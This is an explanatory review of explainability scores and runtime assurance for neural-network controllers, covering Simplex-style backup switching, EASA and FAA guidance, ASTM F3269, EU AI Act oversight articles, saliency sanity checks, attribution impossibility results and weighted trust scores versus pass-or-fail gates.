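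No monitor of this kind can detect a change that affects only the correct answers. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this by altering only the labels, which left every label-free measurement unchanged. A driving equivalent would be a city reversing the priority at a junction without changing how the junction looks. The car's camera images, predictions and explanations would stay the same, but the predictions would now be wrong.

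Comparing several models is an alternative to monitoring explanations. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between predictive models to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. The paper reports few false alarms under harmless shifts and derives how much data the method needs to detect harmful ones. The method resembles the ensembles that gave better warnings than heatmaps in the driving simulator.

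### No controller in the loop

Shakhovska and colleagues classify text, medical records and sentiment, and assess damage to bridges. None of their experiments involves a controller that acts on a machine. Their bridge study covers 17 war-damaged bridges in Ukraine. A simple rule classified ten of them as damaged, and the certificate flagged two of those for inspectors because the satellite data were unreliable. The certificate graded the data and did not use an explanation.

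In the experiment most similar to a vehicle, the system combines several sources of information, as a car combines its sensors, and gives less weight to a source whose data have drifted. On video clips of people speaking, this reduced the error from 51.1% to 43.1% when the language channel failed. Weighting each source by the model's confidence didn't help, because confidence in the damaged channel stayed high. Shakhovska and colleagues write that their method does not hurt performance in normal conditions, but on Reddit it raised the error from 22.7% to 25.4%. The weights depend on drift and confidence, so this experiment doesn't test the explanation certificate either.

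A moving machine poses two further problems. First, the monitor's published readings cover whole months or years, while the cart in the first section needed a check every 0.2 seconds. Second, the machine needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. A classifier can leave a post for a person to review, but a cart keeps rolling if its controller stops steering. Shakhovska and colleagues suggest switching from the full network to a smaller one, then to a readable surrogate and finally to fixed rules. This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that they don't prove that the fixed rules would keep a machine safe.

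The alarm would also have to come before the cart reached its 12 m switching distance, or the backup controller might not be able to stop the cart in time.

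## What European rules and aviation standards ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft and their equipment in the European Union. In its guidance on AI, EASA calls for explanations but sets no minimum score for them, whereas the certificate that Shakhovska and colleagues propose includes one. EASA does call for numerical measures of how well a neural network performs, and for monitoring once the network is in service. Most of these requests are still guidance or draft regulation.

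### From concept papers to rules

EASA develops its approach in non-binding concept papers and turns it into regulation through rulemaking task RMT.0742. In September, EASA (2026) summarised the main documents in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

| Document | Date | What it covers | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Machine learning that assists people or works with them | Published guidance |
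| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General requirements for the same kinds of system | Comments closed, EASA's responses awaited |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Comments closed on 12 August |
| Second proposal | Planned | Will apply the general requirements to individual domains of aviation | Awaited |

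The consultation on the November proposal was due to last three months, according to AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026, so EASA presumably extended the deadline.

EASA says it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with features that existing rules don't cover. The UK CAA uses the same framework in its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*.

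### Which controllers the proposal covers

EASA sorts AI by how much authority it has. At Level 1 it assists a person, who makes every decision. At Level 2 it can act automatically while a person supervises and can override it. Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human intervention. A network that steered a taxiing aircraft would probably be Level 2 if a pilot supervised it, and would be Level 3 if nobody did.

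The November proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. It also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide from the drone-pilot website 120mAGL. EASA confirms both exclusions in broad terms in Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*. Engineers may still retrain a network on the ground and install the new version through a controlled, documented change.

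At least for now, these limits exclude many of the controllers for which runtime assurance looks most useful. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, tells Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Level 2 or the first stage of Level 3 before 2035, and none before 2050 for systems that people cannot override.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits than EASA. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, whereas EASA would let a Level 2 system take some decisions itself. The association also said that a black box is unsuitable if nobody can understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. Read literally, that test would rule out most large neural networks, but EASA would accept an opaque network if other evidence bounds the risk.

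### Explanations for engineers, investigators and crews

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) identifies three kinds of explanation in EASA's approach. Developers need one while they build the system, users need another during operation, and the organisations that govern and maintain the system need a third afterwards.

EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the Issue 02 of 2024, turns these needs into objectives for the applicant, usually the manufacturer. For engineers, investigators and others who don't operate the system, the applicant should:

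- list who needs explanations and what each group needs to know
- document the methods that will provide them
- record enough data during operation to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and make that data retrievable.

Under the objectives for crews and other users, explanations should be clear and unambiguous, with a level of detail that suits the task, the situation and the user's expertise. They should arrive in time to be useful, and the user should be able to ask for more. The applicant should also make sure that the explanations are valid.

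If a shadow disrupts the camera guidance of a taxiing aircraft, the pilot immediately needs a short message, such as "camera guidance unreliable, take over". An engineer can wait a day for the camera image, the network's estimates and a heatmap. A VeriX explanation, which takes nearly two minutes for even the smallest taxiing network, could help the engineer but not the pilot.

Issue 02 also counts several runtime checks as part of explainability. The system should report its confidence in an output, check that its inputs and outputs stay within specified limits, and record the results. Scoring explanations and monitoring a network are separate activities in most research, but under EASA's guidance a warning that a camera image is unfamiliar can be part of the explanation.

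Proposed Issue 03 keeps the distinction between audiences. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes "operational" explanations for users and "development" explanations for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. It adds that full transparency would be useless to a pilot mid-flight.

### Numbers for performance

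None of the objectives in Issue 02 sets a minimum level of explainability. EASA's September summary, which also covers the newer documents, gives only a qualitative standard, that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". An applicant could submit a fidelity score as evidence that an explanation is valid, but would have to argue that the score was high enough.

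Performance is different. EASA's objectives call for quantifiable generalisation bounds, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). Such a bound limits how much worse a network could do on new data than on the data used to assess it. One simple version applies to a finished network tested on *n* fresh, independent examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

|true error rate − measured error rate| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

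With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. If the network got 3% of the test images wrong, its true error rate would be at most about 4.4%. The bound does not apply to images from different conditions, and it is far too loose to establish a failure rate of one in a billion.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* therefore concludes that statistical testing alone cannot meet the objectives and turns to formal verification. Its example is Reluplex, a program that researchers used to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

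EASA also wants evidence that an applicant's data and tests cover the whole operational design domain, meaning the full range of conditions in which the system should work. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach that EASA suggests, which is to divide the range of each condition into intervals and check every combination. If there are *d* conditions with *m* intervals each,

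number of combinations = *m*ᵈ

Three conditions with four intervals each, such as time of day, cloud cover and runway wetness, give 64 combinations. A combination with no samples, such as a wet runway under a low sun, shows a gap in the data. Eight conditions with ten intervals each give 100 million combinations, and most will have no samples however much data the applicant collects.

In conventional aviation software, engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. They lose this link with neural networks, and the declared domain partly replaces it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier EASA report that calls the link "statistical rather than deterministic" in machine learning. A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input, although the paper claims otherwise. Tracing is difficult because nobody wrote down why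 that output is the right one.

According to mefby's essay, the proposed Issue 03 would also let EASA lower the level of assurance required of an AI system by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. This could never apply to the most catastrophic failures. The essay mentions no similar allowance for systems that are easier to explain.

### Monitoring after approval

EASA's proposal requires monitoring over months of service as well as from second to second. EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them, and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. If pilots had to take over from a taxiing system in 1 of every 200 runs during its first month and in 1 of every 80 by its sixth, the trend would suggest that something had changed, perhaps the runway markings or the camera, even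 if no single run was dangerous. Ground monitoring of NASA's mapping rovers works in a similar way.

Problems that develop within seconds need an onboard fallback. Under Issue 02, the applicant can add a layer of protection if explanations and evidence about training leave some risk uncovered. For example, the system can monitor the network's output in real time and hand over to a conventional backup, an arrangement known as the Simplex architecture.

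According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 describes two forms of supervision for Level 3, where no person is watching. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" does the monitoring in place of a person.

Remote oversight depends on how quickly the person can react. If the cart from the first section raised an alert and its remote operator took three seconds to brake, the cart would travel 30 m at full speed before it began to slow and need 40 m to stop instead of 12. Delegated oversight avoids this delay, but the oversight system needs to be as trustworthy as the monitor and backup controller in a runtime assurance design.

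### What ASTM F3269 requires

The main industry standard for such designs is ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard published by the standards body ASTM International. It covers aircraft that contain a "complex function", which engineers cannot adequately verify by conventional methods. The standard applies whatever technology the function uses, such as a neural network. The first version, from 2017, applied to unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general.

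The design follows the pattern described in the first section, with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more backup controllers, which the standard calls recovery functions. It also includes an input manager, which checks the data that the other safety parts rely on. All of these parts have to meet the level of assurance that the hazard demands. The designer also has to show that the monitor will act early enough for the recovery to succeed. The cart's 12 m rule counted only the 0.2 seconds between checks. If the monitor also needed 0.05 seconds to compute its answer and the brakes took 0.3 seconds to engage, the switching distance would be

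*d* = *v*²/2*a* + *v*(*T* + *T*compute + *T*brake) = 10 + 10 × 0.55 = 15.5 m

For the taxiing aircraft, the input manager would need a trusted source of position data that is independent of the camera network. Checking that the network's estimate is plausible would not be enough.

ASTM F3269 does not require an explanation of the complex function. A manufacturer could comply with the standard and still need to do more to meet EASA's framework, which also covers how the network was trained and what its users are told.

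### The American regulator and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap sets out principles rather than detailed objectives like EASA's. The FAA plans to introduce AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses, and to draw on industry standards. It treats systems that finish learning before they enter service and systems that continue to learn as different assurance problems. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, since this obscures who is responsible for it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from August 2026, still describes both agencies' documents as initial guidance.

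Both agencies are likely to rely on a standard that industry is still writing. Working Group 114 of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and committee G-34 of SAE, an American engineering society, are preparing it together. MAA (2025), a notice from Britain's military aviation regulator, describes it as a process standard for developing and certifying safety-related products that use AI. EUROCAE will publish its version as ED-324, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives December 2026 as the target date.

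A process standard specifies the steps developers take and the evidence they keep. It can require a team to define the explanations its users need and to check those explanations, without specifying how interpretable a neural network must be. The MAA notice recommends that early uses of machine learning keep their models fixed after training and stay within a defined operational domain.

### Logs, transparency and a way to stop

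The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI in every industry, but most of its requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles relate closely to explanation and monitoring.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system could become dangerous and monitor it in use. Another article requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and TRACE takes its retention period from that rule. Article 12 doesn't require a rationale for each decision, so a record of inputs, outputs and alarms could be enough.

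Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's limitations and foreseeable risks, and state its accuracy along with the metrics used to measure it. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but the Act does not require a score for explanations.

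Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. A warehouse robot can do this by braking, but an aircraft in flight cannot safely halt, so its stop button needs to hand control to a backup controller. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

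These duties apply only indirectly to civil aircraft, motor vehicles and other products covered by certain existing safety laws. For these products, lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write the detailed rules for each sector. Article 108 sets out this obligation for aviation, and EASA presents the November proposal as its response to that article. The Act may apply more directly to the phone-network controllers that Belter and Głąbowski describe, because its list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure.

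The indirect route gives EASA some flexibility in applying Article 14, which refers to oversight by "natural persons" (human beings). According to mefby, EASA intends delegated oversight, in which software does the overseeing, to satisfy that article. That is hard to reconcile with the wording, unless people count as overseeing the aircraft because they designed, approved and monitor the software. Delegated oversight might still be safer when a person would react too late.

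The high-risk duties have not taken effect yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing safety laws cover. Binding requirements for aircraft follow EASA's own timetable.

### Whether explanation scores fit the Act

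In *Metrics, Explainability and the European AI Act Proposal* (2022), written when the Act was still a draft, Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues argue that a suitable metric should focus on risk, work for any kind of model, account for the reader's purpose, and be intelligible and accessible. The common scores do poorly on these criteria. Counting nodes works only for decision trees. The deletion test works for almost any model but doesn't account for risk or the reader's purpose. It gave the same result for the sensible toy controller and for the one that barely braked on a dry day.

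Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* that the draft AI Act did not require explanation methods or ban black boxes, and relied instead on documentation and human oversight.

The disagreement is about what a person must know to "interpret" an output. Suppose the provider of a taxiing system states in the instructions that its position estimates are accurate to within 1 m between 9 am and 2 pm, and unreliable when shadows cross the runway. A pilot could use the estimates sensibly without knowing which pixels produced them. If such instructions satisfy Article 13, the fidelity of a heatmap has little to do with compliance. If interpreting an output means knowing the reasons for it, the provider needs an explanation method and some way to show that the method works.

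The final wording favours the first reading, because it requires information that explains outputs only where applicable. Fidelity would still matter if a provider supplied explanations, because a misleading explanation could make oversight worse.

### What certification experts expect

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 experts in AI, explanation methods and certification about how explainable AI (XAI) methods could help to develop and certify safe systems.

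The experts considered explanation methods more useful for development than for certification. These methods can expose biases and faults in a model, which a developer can then correct. For example, if a heatmap shows that a network steers by the edge of a shadow, an engineer has a reason to retrain it. A certifier needs comprehensive and correct information about the system, and the experts expected explanations to contribute little to that. Even a hundred normal-looking heatmaps would not be grounds to conclude that the network never steers by shadows.

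Fifteen interviews can bring out the main arguments, but they can't measure how common an opinion is. Even if the 15 interviewees had been a random sample of their profession and had all agreed on some point, up to about 18% of their colleagues could still disagree (at 95% confidence). They were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. The study also collected opinions about explanation methods in general and did not test any method on a certification case. A method such as VeriX, which proves its result for one image at a time, meets the demand for correct information better than an ordinary heatmap does, but it is no closer to being comprehensive.

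## What an explanation score can and cannot guarantee about safety

Most of the methods for taxiing, driving, logging and certification do not provide the correct and comprehensive evidence that the certification experts wanted, as a side-by-side comparison shows.

| Method | Score or check | Effect while the machine runs | Proof and its assumptions | Only measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex-style switch | Whether the next state lies in the safety envelope | Backup controller takes over | Machine stays in the envelope if it starts there and the model, sensors and backup are right | 13 pilots saved by the F-16 system by 2023 |
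| Assurance measure for taxiing | Probability of being within 2 m of the centreline | Continue, slow down or stop | None | Violations caught in one simulator |
| SYSAI | Map of conditions in which taxiing succeeds | Switch to another network or a fallback | None | Success of simulated runs, without testing the switching |
| VeriX | Pixels that are enough to hold the estimate steady | None | Estimate stays within tolerance if those pixels are fixed and the others vary within a bound | Explanation size and computing time |
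| ThirdEye | How unusual the heatmap is | Alarm, with no tested response | None | Failures predicted in one simulator |
| Shield with decision trees | Risk of each action; size of the trees | Shield blocks risky actions; tree size has no effect | No violation at a risk threshold of zero, if the model is accurate | Tree sizes and a few crashes in training |
| TRACE | Completeness of the decision log | None | None | Scores from 50 simulated seconds |
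| Assumption checks for phone networks | Whether a decision's assumptions still hold | Change, delay or reject the action | None | Nothing yet |
| Replayed crashes | Obstacles that reproduce or prevent the crash | None | None beyond the replayed scenes | Crashes avoided in two simulators |
| Competence envelope | Coverage, and similarity to a reference profile | Proposed refusal to answer | Prediction tests can miss a dormant fault | Results mostly on text |

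Only the switch and the shield come with a proof about what the machine will do, and both would work equally well without explanations. No row of the table contains a proof that connects an explanation score to the machine's movements.

### A readable cart that crashes

The cart from the first section shows why the connection is missing. Suppose its whole controller is one rule, "brake fully when an obstacle is within 5 m". The rule is its own explanation, so its fidelity is perfect, and as a decision tree it has a single question and two leaves. But at 10 m/s the cart needs 12 m. If it starts to brake at exactly 5 m, it hits the obstacle at

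√(10² − 2 × 5 × 5) = 7.1 m/s

Changing the 5 to a 12 would prevent the crash and leave the tree size and the fidelity as they were.

A second cart could use a network with millions of weights that nobody can interpret, along with a correct switch that overrides it at 12 m. Even if the network outputs full-speed commands all the way to the obstacle, the cart will stop in time, provided that the assumptions about the brakes and sensors hold. Explainability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

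A readable rule makes its fault easy to find. Anyone who knows the braking distance will see within seconds that 5 m is too short, whereas the same fault in a network could go unnoticed for years. This is a good reason to prefer readable controllers. But the braking distance isn't in the rule, so the reader has to know it and compare the two, and a readability score doesn't record whether anyone made that comparison.

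### Heatmaps of an untrained network

The scores discussed so far at least describe the controller correctly, but some explanation methods do not. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. The tests used image classifiers, including a large network trained on photographs and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

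Their model test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and compares the heatmaps before and after. One version randomises the layers one after another, starting with the layer nearest the output, until no trained weights remain. Another randomises a single layer at a time while the others keep their trained weights. A heatmap that stays the same throughout cannot explain what the network learned.

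For their data test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. They trained a network on these images until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, although it could only guess on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer of the network, passed the test because their heatmaps changed when the network was randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed because its heatmap stayed almost the same however much of the network was randomised. Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM, also failed. The heatmaps from both failed methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without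 using a trained network.

The results for Integrated Gradients, and for the simpler method of multiplying each gradient by its pixel's brightness, depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps. A bird was still recognisable by eye after they randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values had changed, and a rank correlation that took signs into account fell to zero almost immediately.

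A four-pixel example shows how this happens. Suppose the pixels have brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the gradients are 0.2, −0.6, 0.9 and −0.4. Multiplying each brightness by its gradient gives 0, 0, 0.9 and −0.4. Random gradients of −0.7, 0.3, −0.8 and 0.5 give 0, 0, −0.8 and 0.5. The dark pixels get zero whatever the network has learned, so a heatmap of absolute values highlights the same two pixels both times, in a pattern that comes from the image.

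An edge detector could also score well on stability, because nearly identical images have nearly identical edges. The stability score measures how similar explanations are to each other, without testing whether they match the network's behavior.

The tests can rule a method out, but passing them doesn't establish that the method is right. For example, an explanation of the toy controller could list the correct shares in reverse order, giving rain the 0.7 that belongs to closeness. That explanation would be wrong, but it would still pass the model test because it changes whenever the weights change.

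Even failing a sanity check can depend on how the test is designed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later version of the test that combines several objects in one image to control where the relevant features are. Guided backpropagation passes that version. The paper also lists plain gradients among the methods that failed the original tests, which contradicts Adebayo and colleagues' account. It cites further work that applied sanity checks to measures of faithfulness and found them unreliable, so a high fidelity score may need checking before it is used to support any other claim.

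The results are fairly encouraging for ThirdEye, which uses SmoothGrad, because SmoothGrad heatmaps based on plain gradients changed substantially in the data test. But the tested networks classified pictures rather than steering a car, so someone would have to repeat the tests on DAVE-2 to see whether this holds.

### Why a positive share need not mean more braking

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a popular class of methods, an attribution doesn't establish what would happen if an input changed, although people often use attributions to predict this. If one of these methods gives closeness a large positive share in the braking, it doesn't follow that the cart will brake harder as it gets closer.

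The class consists of methods with two properties. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline, which is a set of reference inputs:

Σ shareⱼ = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline

An attribution method is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which researchers often cite as reasons to trust the methods.

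Two brake controllers that depend only on closeness show what goes wrong. In the sound one, the braking equals the closeness. In the faulty one, the braking rises steadily from 0 to 1 as closeness goes from 0 to 0.75, then falls steadily back to 0 as closeness reaches 1. The faulty cart lets go of the brakes just before impact. At a closeness of 0.8, the two compare as follows:

| Measurement | Sound controller | Faulty controller |
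|---|---|---|
| Braking now | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, with closeness 0 as the baseline | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SHAP, with all values of closeness equally likely | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Deletion test (closeness set to 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gradient | 1 | −4 |
| Braking at a closeness of 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Completeness requires Integrated Gradients to attribute the whole change in output from the baseline to the inputs, and closeness is the only input here. Both controllers output 0.8 at this point and 0 at the baseline, so closeness gets 0.8 in both. Their average braking is also the same, 0.5, so SHAP gives closeness 0.3 in both. The deletion test can't distinguish them either. At a closeness of 1, the faulty controller's output is back at 0, so Integrated Gradients attributes nothing to closeness, even though a small change in closeness would alter the braking sharply.

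The table also shows that explanation methods can disagree. For the faulty controller, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and the deletion test all give closeness a positive value, while the gradient is negative. All four values are calculated correctly. Integrated Gradients compares the current input with a distant baseline, whereas the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change from the current input. An engineer who went with the majority would conclude that braking increases as the obstacle gets closer, when a small step closer would actually reduce it.

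Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the input or that it falls. They score the user by the worst-case rate of correct answers under each hypothesis. Tossing a coin scores 50% under both, and always giving the same answer scores 100% under one and 0% under the other, so uninformed guessing always totals 100%. Their theorem implies that a user who sees only a complete and linear attribution cannot be sure of a higher total. The theorem requires continuous inputs, a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood in question, and a class of models flexible enough to contain shapes like the faulty controller's. Neural networks of ordinary size are flexible enough, but weighted sums are not, which is why the toy controller's shares could be trusted.

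Bilodeau and colleagues cite a practical example of this mistake, a study of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values (the quantities SHAP estimates) to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' relative survival. The equivalent for a vehicle would be to stop monitoring a sensor because its average share was small.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a particular trained network behaves like the faulty controller. In experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods could also fail to predict the model's behaviour. Gradients did better on questions about small changes, but they can still miss a fault. At a closeness of 0.7, the faulty controller's gradient is positive, which looks reassuring but doesn't reveal that the brakes will release.

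Their remedy is to decide exactly what to find out and then run the model repeatedly. Testing the faulty controller at a hundred values of closeness would immediately reveal the fault. Testing every combination of three inputs at a hundred values each takes a million runs, and a camera image has thousands of pixels, so questions about images have to be narrow.

The later paper *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that standard attributions can fail on very simple functions too, with just one group of correlated inputs, but it also proves a positive result for methods that assign a share to a whole group. In the first section's rule, brake = closeness × speed, each input seemed to account for the entire output. Treating the two inputs as a group avoids this problem, but it doesn't show what each one does separately.

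### Where runtime checks fail

The switch at 12 m avoids all these difficulties because it does not depend on why the network chose a command. One of its own weaknesses is that it covers only the hazards in its specification, so a monitor that checks only for obstacles ahead will not respond to a truck approaching from the side.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates how much a simple specification can leave out. One analysis sorted 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers into 37 categories, but automatic emergency braking deals mainly with collisions ahead. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but had no effect on sideways collisions at intersections. Some harm involves no collision. San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis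 obstructed emergency services, and a collision monitor would have recorded those trips as safe.

Even a complete specification doesn't help if the monitor's information about its surroundings is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish between guards that rely on AI for perception and guards that don't. A guard that keeps a drone inside permitted airspace can use an ordinary navigation system. A guard for a self-driving car usually needs the positions of other road users, which often only a neural network can supply.

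In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona detected a pedestrian walking a bicycle but did not classify her consistently, and it hit and killed her. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The laser scanner's label then switched between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "unknown". The software that combined the sensor data kept switching which sensor it prioritized and never determined where she was heading. A car at 40 mph that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in about 3.6 seconds, so at that speed there would have been time to stop.

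A simpler monitor would ask only whether something is in the way, as the classical laser detector in Bansal and colleagues' design does. Its guarantee covers an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height *y* satisfies

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm. If *k* were 0.02 and *b* were 10 cm, an obstacle 12 m away would have to be at least 34 cm tall, and a pallet lying flat would fall outside the guarantee.

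Ignoring an object's type also has a drawback, because it can cause needless stops. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, the main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the simple backup detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. They suggest a middle layer that changes lanes earlier, so that the backup seldom has to act. Bansal and colleagues instead reduce needless stops with safety software that reports which limit the AI's command broke and lets the AI try again. The software takes over only if the new command is also unsafe.

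In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose having neural networks describe the scene in explicit terms, such as objects and distances, that other software can check. They acknowledge that sensor noise and distribution shift will carry over into this description. They want the network's interface to report "unknown" when it can't meet its stated conditions, instead of presenting a guess as fact. Their research agenda lists writing the specifications and keeping the description faithful to the real scene as open problems.

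Adding a second AI system to guard the first helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If a controller and its guard each fail once in 10,000 demands, and their failures are unrelated, they fail together once in 100 million demands. But if the guard also fails in 1% of the scenes where the controller fails, joint failures occur once in a million demands, a hundred times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to verify that failures are unrelated, because some scenes are hard for any system. For example, they doubt that any training set included a case like the San Francisco accident in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving car, which dragged them several yards.

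A correct alarm can also come too late, and a filter can prevent every crash yet defeat the purpose of the trip. Both problems appear in the experiments of Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. Their simulated car has to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel budget runs out. They made the route planner issue bad commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, which were safe as far as traffic was concerned. Each method had 108 runs:

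| Runtime check | Missions completed | Bad mission commands detected | Runs entering a restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex (collisions and road edges) | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Mission rules and traffic safety, predicted ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex monitor worked as designed, but its design did not account for the mission. The monitor in the third row detected many of the bad commands but saved no missions, because it often reacted too late. Looking ahead made the difference between detecting bad commands and saving the mission.

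The result partly reflects the test's design, since Tsai and Hariri injected the same kinds of fault that their monitor looks for. A mission that failed for another reason would need another rule. More than a quarter of the missions still failed, and the car still entered restricted areas, which matters for safety if the area is a pedestrian zone, for example.

### One trust number or separate conditions

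*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) argues that a single number combining many partial checks should not be used to authorise an action. The paper concerns AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools, but the argument applies to any machine that must decide whether to proceed.

A typical trust score adds up warning signals *mᵢ* with weights *wᵢ* and refuses the action if the total reaches a threshold τ:

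refuse if Σ *wᵢmᵢ* ≥ τ

Suppose the cart uses a weight of 0.45 for an obstacle within 12 m, 0.30 for a faulty sensor and 0.25 for an unstable explanation, with a threshold of 0.6. If there is an obstacle within 12 m but the sensor is working and the heatmap is steady, the total is only 0.45. This is below the threshold, so the AI controller stays in charge and the cart may crash.

Zabolotnii found this pattern in a software vendor's introductory example, which has a threshold of 0.6 for quarantining a message. A message that was 85% likely to be asking for someone's credentials scored only 0.38 and got through. (The same vendor's more detailed guide sets a separate limit for each hazard.)

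The proposed alternative is a set of pass-or-fail conditions, called gates. They check, for instance, that the action is within the agent's permitted bounds, that the agent's information is up to date, and that a qualified person is free to review the action if necessary. Any gate that fails or has an unknown result blocks the action. Scores may still influence what happens next, such as which component tries again, but they can't override a gate.

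Zabolotnii compared the rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent tried to write a file. Half contained a fault and half were harmless. Of the 63 faults that should have been blocked, the weighted sum let through 56 with the vendor's example settings, and the gates let through none. Of the 24 faults that should have gone to human review, the weighted sum let through all 24, while the gates let through 7 before Zabolotnii repaired the detectors and none afterwards.

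But a weighted sum with better settings made exactly the same decisions as the gates in every case. Zabolotnii proves when this happens. Suppose that every signal is either 0 or 1, that both rules use the same signals, and that each signal occurs alone in at least one case. Then the two rules always agree if and only if

0 < τ ≤ the smallest weight

With no signals, the total is 0 and both rules allow the action. If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any one signal is enough for a refusal, as with gates. If the threshold is higher than some signal's weight, the sum rule allows an action when only that signal is present, but the gate rule refuses it.

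The title therefore overstates the result. A score can be as strict as the gates if its threshold is set so that good signals can't offset a bad one. For the cart, the threshold would have to be at most 0.25, and an unstable heatmap alone would then stop the cart in an empty hall. An advantage of gates is that the designer has to consider which signals should be able to stop the system on their own. Distance to an obstacle is clearly one of them. An unstable explanation probably isn't enough reason to stop, but it might be a reason for an engineer to look at the recording later.

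Neither rule can make up for a missing detector, so a cart that can't detect pallets will hit them under either one. When an AI model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing the detectors or the earlier cases, the gates and the well-tuned sum let through the same 35 of 79 faults. Some of these were flaws in the test or faults that the detectors were never meant to catch. Excluding them leaves 16 misses out of 62, or about a quarter.

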